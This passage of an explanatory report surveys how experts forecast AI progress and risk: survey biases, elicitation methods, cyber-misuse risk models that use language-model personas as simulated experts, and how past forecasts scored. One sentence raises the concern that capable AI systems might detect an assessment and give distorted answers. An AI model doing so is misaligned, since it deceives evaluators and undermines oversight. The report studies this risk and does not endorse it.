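Even a large and reliable difference between groups doesn't show which group to correct, as with the two camps in the persuasion study. Both may be wrong in the same direction. Only comparing forecasts with outcomes can measure each group's bias, and the record of which groups have been more accurate on AI is still short.

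### Employees of AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies may know the results of unreleased models and the plans for training the next ones. They may also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to take such a job. Both their knowledge and their interests could therefore lead them to give earlier dates than other experts. But their interests don't all favor the same answers, because a company may gain from optimism about AI's abilities when it wants investment and from playing down the risks when it wants to avoid regulation.

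Suppose outsiders give a milestone a 30% chance within 10 years and employees give it 60%. The employees' odds are 3.5 times as high. If the whole gap comes from inside knowledge, the analyst should use 60%. If it all comes from self-interest or from who takes these jobs, the analyst should use 30%. If each explains half the gap in log-odds, the analyst should use about 44%. An analyst who excludes employees because of their conflict of interest is treating their knowledge as worthless. Giving them extra weight for that knowledge is only right if they are unbiased.

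Test questions could help separate employees' inside knowledge from bias due to their interests or selection. Inside knowledge should make employees more accurate on short-term questions about what AI will be able to do, and this advantage should shrink once the models are public. Bias should also appear on questions where employees know nothing special, such as how quickly hospitals or construction firms will adopt AI. If employees were accurate about next year's models but predicted adoption too early, the analyst could trust their capability forecasts and correct their adoption forecasts. As with seed questions, employees should skip any test questions about their own company's unreleased products.

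Current surveys include too few employees of leading AI companies for such a test. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and ESPAI's "industry" category covers far more than the leading companies. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of these companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median LEAP expert does. But chief executives speaking in public have different incentives from employees answering a confidential survey, so a correction estimated from one group may not suit the other.

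### Asking experts what others will say

All these corrections depend on outcomes, which may be decades away. Some methods instead ask respondents to predict one another's answers, because researchers can check those predictions as soon as the survey closes.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose researchers vote on whether a milestone will arrive within 10 years. If it will, 40% of them have already seen an encouraging result, compared with only 10% if it won't. They all know these rates and start from even odds. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen such a result should give the milestone an 80% chance and vote yes, while someone who hasn't should give it 40% and vote no. The yes-voters expect 34% of the votes to be yes, and the no-voters expect 22%.

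| | The milestone will arrive | It will not |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of yes votes | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted share | 27% | 23% |
| Majority answer | No | No |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

The majority says no in both cases, so a simple vote can't distinguish them. The surprisingly popular answer is right in both. Nobody is sure which case is real, so the average prediction of the share who say yes always falls between 10% and 40%, and the actual share is above that average only if the milestone is coming.

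The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, turns the same idea into a payment. Part of a respondent's score is

ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share giving this answer)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Another part rewards accurate predictions of the shares. In the example, a researcher who believes the answer is yes expects about 0.17 from the formula for saying so, and −0.12 for saying no. A researcher who believes it is no expects 0.02 for honesty and −0.33 for lying. Honesty pays because people who hold an opinion have, in that opinion, a piece of evidence that it is more common than others realise.

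Both methods require respondents to agree on how the evidence would be distributed in each case. This is plausible for questions where some people know the answer, but doubtful for an event without precedent. The "surprisingly popular" rule also fails if people misjudge how their colleagues will vote. Suppose enthusiasts are so prominent that the no-voters expect half the votes to be yes. The average prediction of the yes share rises to 44%, above the actual 40%, so the rule selects no even though the milestone is coming. An error that the whole field shares is worse still, because respondents would make it in their own answers and expect it in everyone else's, and paying them for honesty can't remove it.

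ESPAI doesn't collect the predictions these methods need. It has asked respondents how much they disagree with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist, and in 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". In its scenario question, LEAP asks experts to predict what share of the panel will choose each scenario in 2030, but doesn't ask for their own view. If LEAP asked for both and had the panel vote now as well as in 2030, it could test whether surprisingly common opinions turn out to be right.

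Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock described reciprocal scoring in 2021. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group and is paid for getting close to it. The Forecasting Research Institute used the method for long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its median may be to work out the right answer. The method can therefore reward effort on questions about 2100, for which a payment based on the outcome would come too late.

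Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward an unusual opinion, however well founded. An expert who believes a milestone has a 60% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 20%, earns most by answering 20%. Both groups might also settle on a familiar figure, such as the median from the last published survey. An employee who has seen an unreleased model has a particularly strong reason to leave that knowledge out of their answer, because the other group hasn't seen the model. A survey that uses reciprocal scoring should therefore also ask for each expert's own probability, and payment shouldn't depend on that answer.

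## How do AI risk models use these distributions, and can language models replace the experts?

Some questions are too complicated for an expert to answer with one distribution. An example is how much more damage criminals would do each year if they could use an AI system of a given ability. To answer this directly, an expert would have to judge the number of criminals, their chance of success and the damage from each attack at once. With a risk model, experts estimate these parameters separately, and the model calculates the total.

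*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a quantitative AI risk model. The analyst chooses a scenario, splits it into parameters, estimates their values in a world without AI and how those values change as AI becomes more capable, and combines the results by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cybercrime. A team led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wrote both papers.

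### Splitting one question into parameters

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The team modelled nine combinations, such as phishing by amateurs and ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The expected annual damage in a scenario is

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

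The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails. The experts estimate the chance of completing each step assuming that the attacker has completed the one before. This matters because attackers who complete the first step may be more skilled than the rest. If half of all attackers complete the first step, and 80% of those complete the second, the chance of success is 40%. If the experts instead used the success rate for the second step among all attackers, say 50%, the result would be 25%.

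Splitting an attack into steps makes each judgement easier, and a narrow step is easier to relate to a test of AI ability. But splitting can also introduce errors. A detailed model leaves out any route to success that its builders didn't think of, whereas an expert judging the whole attack may allow for it. Experts may also imagine different versions of the attack, so that their estimates for the separate steps don't describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate each step.

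The estimates for a world without AI come from incident reports and published statistics, and a specialist reviews each model. To test whether these reviews work, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test involved only one person. Good data are also scarce, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet.

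### From a benchmark score to a parameter

The cyber models measure AI ability with two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench is built on 40 real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark, from easy to hard. For each chosen task, the experts then estimated each parameter, assuming that the task was the hardest an AI system could solve and that attackers had full access to the system. They were to assume that the system solves that task more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder. Each set of five answers gives points on a curve that links AI ability to the parameter.

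When a company releases a new AI system, an analyst can use its benchmark score to read the new value off this curve, without calling the experts back. But the curve ends at the hardest task, so it can't distinguish a system that only just solves everything from a far more capable one. Using the curve also means assuming that all AI systems master the tasks in the same order, which isn't always true. And neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on it.

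The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They worked on only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. That model has ten parameters with five tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates. Each estimate was a four-step interval (lowest value, highest value, best guess and confidence) with written reasons. The experts gave two rounds of answers under the IDEA protocol, a process that Murray and colleagues say takes weeks or months.

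The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Some answers suggest that the experts found the work difficult. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same value for all five tasks.

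### Combining the estimates by simulation

The analyst first fits a curve to each expert's answers for each parameter. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities get a PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum a to a maximum b and has its peak at the expert's best guess m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

If an expert's curve for the number of criminal groups runs from 10 to 110 with a peak at 30, the mean is 40.

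A Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each parameter from that expert's curves, and calculates the annual damage. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so this distribution is an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' views on annual damage.

The total is much more uncertain than the parameters. Suppose that an analyst multiplies three of them:

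| Factor | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 333 to 3,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 0.67% to 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $167,000 to $1.5 million |

Each range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, so its top is nine times its bottom. If the factors follow lognormal curves, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the median annual damage is $10 million. The rest of the distribution depends on whether the factors tend to be high or low together:

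| Correlation between each pair of factors (on a logarithmic scale) | 90% range of annual damage | Mean annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $1.5 million to $67 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $0.7 million to $147 million | $38 million |
| 1 | $0.4 million to $270 million | $74 million |

With independent factors, the top of the range is 45 times the bottom, because a low value of one factor often offsets a high value of another. The top would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times the bottom if the factors had a correlation of 1, since no offsetting would occur. The correlation also changes the mean, which these models report as expected damage. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence could therefore understate the expected damage by a factor of almost four, even if the estimate for each factor is sound.

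There is good reason to expect a correlation. If AI is more useful to criminals than experts think, attackers will probably do better at several steps, and more people will try. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

The simulation does preserve one kind of link between parameters, because each run draws all of them from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple each of three factors, and another thinks it will change none of them. Drawing from one expert at a time multiplies the damage by 27 or by 1, for an average of 14. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor first would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But each expert may be unsure how useful AI will be in general, and the simulation mostly loses the effect of this doubt because it draws each value independently from that expert's curves.

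The distribution of simulated damage from ransomware attacks on small companies is very wide. In the version based on human experts, more than three-quarters of the simulated totals are below the mean. If the distribution were lognormal, this would make the top of its 90% range at least 85 times the bottom. In nearly all of the nine risk models, the distribution becomes wider as AI ability increases, and no single parameter explains most of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

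Even these wide distributions probably understate the risk. The experts gave ranges for averages, such as the average damage per attack, and rare extremes are hard to estimate by intuition. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, the model will tend to underestimate the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Simulated experts in the cyber models

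Nine risk models need thousands of estimates, far more than a few busy specialists can provide. The team therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five personas, which are imaginary security experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The uplift estimates in eight of the nine risk models come from these simulated experts alone.

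The team could compare the simulated experts with human experts only on the ransomware model, which both groups had worked on. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, two quantities that are each 70% lower reduce the total to 9% of what it would have been. In some cases, the human experts' answers implied an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' answers did.

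This doesn't show that the human experts were right. But the simulated experts also contradicted themselves, sometimes rating an AI system that could solve a harder task as less useful to attackers than one that could solve only easier tasks. They differed less from one another than the human experts did. The human experts' distributions of total damage had longer tails for more capable AI systems, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern.

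Ranges that are too narrow can even reverse a result. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI systems of October 2025 appear to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts attributed this to AI tools that could mislead attackers or slow them down. However, they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean. In the earlier example, the number of criminal groups had a range of 10 to 110, a best guess of 30 and a mean of 40. Narrowing the range to 20 to 50 while keeping the best guess at 30 lowers the mean to about 32. If the same happens to three factors, the product of their means falls by about half, even though their best guesses are unchanged.

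### Testing simulated experts against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). In their procedure, a language model facilitates a Delphi study among five personas. The true values of risk parameters are unknown, so the researchers first tested the personas' estimates against the published success rates of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and showed the personas the rest, with descriptions of the agents and tasks. The personas estimated the missing figure once, without feedback, and the researchers averaged their answers.

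| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden results | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Correlation with the true values, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true values, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 (percentage points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other agents | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

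The language models do not seem to have simply remembered the answers. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. On Cybench, which came out earlier, their average errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points when they had to recall the results without seeing any other results. They also responded to evidence. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from knowing the agents' identities.

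This test is easier than the work simulated experts do in a risk model, because filling a gap in a table of scores takes less imagination than judging how many criminals would use an AI system that doesn't exist yet. On CyberGym, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the personas could see, so they had to extrapolate. Risk models often require that kind of extrapolation.

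The personas were also worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no stated confidence level, so these figures can't be compared with an exact target. But if an analyst treated a range with a 39% success rate as nearly certain to contain the true value, the resulting range for the total would be much too narrow.

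### Comparing simulated and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. In the first, by Murray's team, two human panels had estimated the probability that criminals with AI help would complete one step of an attack. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreement with either is weak evidence of accuracy.

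The second was the study of ransomware attacks on small companies. The language models' probabilities were again close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were not. The table gives the panels' median answers for the case where AI can solve the hardest task.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
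| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The product for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 19 times that for GPT-5.1. The written reasons don't explain the gap, since both sets include the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a limited number of targets. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were also well above the human experts', whereas in the original study Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than the experts'. An analyst therefore can't correct simulated experts with one standard adjustment.

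One disagreement had a clear cause. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average, but didn't specify whether to estimate the average for paying victims or for all victims. The human experts assumed paying victims. With each language model, four of the five personas started from $165,000, the average for all victims (30% of $550,000). After the researchers clarified the wording, every persona's estimate for the easiest task was within 6% of $550,000.

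Feedback made this misunderstanding worse. The one Claude Opus 4.1 persona that had interpreted the question as the human experts did first answered $575,000, then lowered its answer to $275,000 after feedback showed that the others were far lower. The answers were anonymous and the feedback included reasons as well as numbers, but neither prevented this conformity. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer on the grounds that the others might have understood the question differently.

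With simulated experts, an analyst can find such a problem and rerun the study the same day. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost about $11. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months.

The third study, from 2019, asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the simulated panels were closest to the human panels near known starting values and diverged from them as the questions required more extrapolation. This is a poor sign for using simulated panels to forecast AI milestones decades away, although nobody knows which panels were more accurate on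 the questions that required more extrapolation either.

### Language models as forecasters

Ordinary forecasting questions allow a fairer comparison between people and language models, because the outcomes eventually become known. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from 2024 in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds. One used a system that retrieved relevant information before forecasting, and the other combined forecasts from several language models. Newer models may well be more accurate.

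ForecastBench, a benchmark for comparing human and AI forecasters, could measure such progress. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it has not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Beating the best human forecasters on world events would not show that a language model can estimate how much a given AI ability helps an attacker. Experts at the workshop behind the report also left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate such parameters.

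### Do many runs of one model count as many experts?

Simulated experts are so cheap that an analyst could easily run a hundred of them. To find out how much variety they provide, Lorenz and Fritz compared answers in the ransomware study:

| Average difference per task, in percentage points | First answers | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same language model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
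| The same persona on different language models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Even before feedback, changing the language model made twice as much difference as changing the persona. Feedback then removed most of the variation among personas, but it could hardly have brought the two language models closer together, because each panel used only one of them. In another test, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas moved the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

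A hundred runs of one language model are much closer to one expert than to a hundred, because extra runs average out random variation in its answers but not errors that every run shares. If an analyst pools nine human experts with a hundred runs of one language model and weights all the answers equally, the model gets 92% of the weight. It makes more sense to average the runs first and count each language model as one expert at most. Even two language models from different companies may share errors, since they probably learned from much of the same text.

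The answers of a simulated panel also vary too little for their spread to be a good measure of uncertainty, particularly after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz think the spread of the first answers and the disagreement between different language models are better signals.

### Limits of the risk models

In a September 2026 report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independent parameters. They find that this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so accounting for every pair in the ransomware model would add 45 correlations to the 50 estimates that each expert already gave. These correlations would also be uncertain, possibly enough to defeat the purpose of including them. Both problems are reasons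 to use models with fewer parameters.

Any set of scenarios also leaves out some of the ways AI could cause harm. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. Such estimates can help compare defences, but they can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release. An estimate is a lower bound only if the figures for the scenarios it includes aren't too high, and the differences between panels leave that in doubt. Most of the models also assume that defenders behave as they do now, although attackers and defenders will both adapt.

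Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might produce different estimates of the annual damage but the same answer about which defence would reduce it most, and that answer would be enough for many decisions.

Using simulated experts is also circular, because the systems providing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. Their answers reflect their training data, and more capable systems might detect that they are part of an assessment and give distorted answers. Policymakers may also trust them less than human experts, even where they are equally accurate. The report doesn't rule out their use but calls for more validation and for human oversight.

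AI risk models are hard to validate because the catastrophes they are meant to anticipate have not happened. Researchers can still test parts of a model by having novices attempt a task with and without AI and comparing the difference in their results with the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials. But the trials can only use existing AI systems, so they can't check the estimates for more capable ones.

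## How accurate have experts' AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until the milestone arrives or the forecast's deadline passes. But experts have also forecast nearer developments, such as next year's best benchmark score, and several teams have compared these forecasts with what happened. Since 2022, experts have usually underestimated benchmark scores. They made no such consistent error in 2016, and their record on AI's economic and social effects is mixed.

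| Record | Forecasters | Questions with outcomes | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | AI researchers | 32 milestones, checked in 2023 | Median answers |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 169 domain experts and superforecasters | 38 of 172, on AI, weapons and climate technology | Individual forecasts and group medians |
| AI Digest survey about 2025 | 421 volunteers | 10 of 11 | Group medians and individual ranges |
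| LEAP, since 2025 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | A few, mostly before their deadlines | Median of each group's individual medians |

### The milestones of 2016

In ESPAI's first wave, experts forecast when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing good Python code, would become feasible. Levermore (2023) took the median answers of the respondents who named years and compared them with the state of AI in February 2023, about six and a half years later. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so he used the forecasts for 5.5 years. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to do about nine of the tasks by then, and judged that it had done ten. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine about the same milestones, also concludes that the experts got the overall pace "just right".

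The experts were less good at predicting which tasks AI would master. Levermore gave their medians a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who knew only that AI would master ten of the 32 tasks, and so gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored almost the same (0.215). Of the seven tasks that the experts gave a 50% to 90% chance, AI had done three. The four it had not done included folding laundry and winning at the computer game StarCraft. Of the 20 tasks that they gave a 10% to 50% chance, it had done six, including writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

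His scoring is rough. He rounded most forecasts down to 10% or 50%, which makes the experts look worse than they were. He also counted only public results, although the survey asked what a lab could do if it tried. He thought the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Still, the score would have been worse if all the forecast dates had been 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so the experts had no obvious bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

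### Benchmarks since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores short-term questions that participants answered in 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

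| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave low probabilities to all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' were lower every time. An earlier Metaculus tournament had a similar result. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

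Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. In late 2024 and early 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range for each question.

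| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
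| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The outcome was above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, but only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The respondents were not typical experts, since half expected HLMI by 2030 and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, which also affected the median forecast for that benchmark. The median was about 30% below the eventual value before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

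LEAP's experts have more clearly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from November and December 2025, which asked what AI's best score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than predicted.

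The size of this miss is harder to interpret because, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems and so many models, the best score can rise partly by luck. The experts were wrong about the best score, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how far they misjudged AI's ability to program.

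The question about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, is still open. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes already exceeded the public's median. The experts' median will be too low if the record rises by another 10% before the end of the year.

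In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compares several groups' forecasts with later events. Todd puts AI's best FrontierMath score at 94% in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had predicted 75% by 2030, and according to Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts had given a median of 90% or more. Todd also gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is higher than the institute's figure and would be eight problems out of 15.

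### A wrong median or a missed range

A calibrated expert's median forecast turns out too low half the time, so a low median is not necessarily a bad forecast. In the survey about 2025, the outcome was above the group's median on five of the seven numerical questions. If each outcome independently had an even chance of being above the median, at least five would be above it 23% of the time.

On average, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80% and much better than in most experiments on overconfidence. Checking the ranges as well as the medians shows that many respondents had a poor central estimate on the revenue question but knew how uncertain it was. The median was little more than half the true figure, yet 58% of the ranges contained that figure.

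The 77% is limited evidence for three reasons. Giving a range was optional, and people who gave one may think more carefully about uncertainty than those who didn't. Everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so a few surprises could have changed the average considerably. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the share of ranges listed for that question may be based on the old value.

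Todd reports that three of his five formal LEAP forecasts were within his ranges and that the two misses were both much too low. If these were LEAP's usual ranges, from the 25% to the 75% quantile, a calibrated forecaster would get about three out of five. The shared direction of the misses is more informative, but both were on AI benchmarks, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and may have had a common cause. Some of the three successes are provisional because their deadlines have not passed.

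Judging how wrong LEAP's experts as a whole were about LiveCodeBench Pro requires their individual quantiles for 2026, not just the published medians. An expert with a median of 14% and a 75% quantile of 35% would have considered a result like GPT-5.2's quite possible, while one with the same median and a 75% quantile of 18% would have been badly overconfident.

### Revenue, adoption, jobs and growth

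Forecasters have made errors in both directions. Metaculus forecasters underestimated performance on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Respondents to the survey about 2025 expected public concern about technology to be more than three times as common as it turned out to be.

Revenue is the clearest underestimate. Epoch AI suggests that part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the year-end figure of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's baseline, and the same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion. The old baseline therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual revenue of $30.4 billion, and the rest comes from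 faster growth than the respondents expected. Forecasts for 2026 also seem to have been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

A poor baseline can make an overestimate of growth look like an underestimate. Todd says most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and that the actual share was 5.7%. But the 2% baseline that LEAP's panellists saw was probably too low, and Murphy and colleagues have since used 4.1% for November 2024. Anyone who started from 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double. If the 5.7% belongs to the same series as the revised baseline, use grew by only about 40%, so these forecasters overestimated growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

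Most forecasters didn't expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. They deserve some credit for this, particularly those who also expected rapid progress on benchmarks. But forecasters predict by default that the economy will carry on much as before, so this success is little evidence of whether they would foresee a large change. LEAP asked more specifically about the share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies who have a year's experience or less. The share was 7% when the panel answered, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expects it to stay close to 7% through 2040, but even the 2026 forecast can't be checked yet.

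Forecasts about risk also had mixed results. Respondents to the survey about 2025 estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI would give people with little training meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. It dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question has no answer. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time.

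### Questions that settle early

Some AI questions can settle early only if AI advances fast enough. If the question is whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030, the answer can become "yes" at any time but can't become "no" until the end of 2030. Similarly, AI's best score on a benchmark can exceed a forecast long before the deadline, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until the deadline passes. The questions that settle early are therefore mostly those where AI did better than expected.

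This can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look biased. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 30% chance of happening within six years, and 30 of them do happen, at a steady rate of five a year. After two years, only ten questions have resolved, all "yes". An analyst who scores only those ten will find that every event happened despite a 30% forecast, for an average Brier score of 0.49. By the deadline, the score over all 100 questions will be 0.21, and 30% of the milestones will have happened, as the forecaster predicted.

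The remedy is to score every question on the same date, including those still open. If the forecaster's curves gave each of the 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening within two years, they implied that ten would happen by then, and ten did. Levermore did something close to this when he checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, including the 22 that AI had not reached. The questions about 2025 also all had the same deadline. These two records show less bias than the early results from LEAP, as one would expect if early settlement exaggerates the error.

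The Olympiad question from the 2022 tournament has a similar problem. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could enter the tally only after AI had won. If AI had failed in 2025, the superforecasters' low probability would have looked accurate, but the question would have remained open. This bias affects the tournament as a whole less, because many of its 38 questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

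Early settlement doesn't explain all of LEAP's errors, because AI would not often reach a calibrated expert's median forecast for 2030 by the start of 2026. But a fair estimate of how often the panel's forecasts are too low won't be possible until the end of 2026, when every forecast for that year can be scored, including those that AI failed to reach.

### Many misses with one cause

Several missed forecasts can be weaker evidence than they appear if the outcomes all depend on one trend, as can happen with seed questions. If the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities. This is 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the domain experts. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

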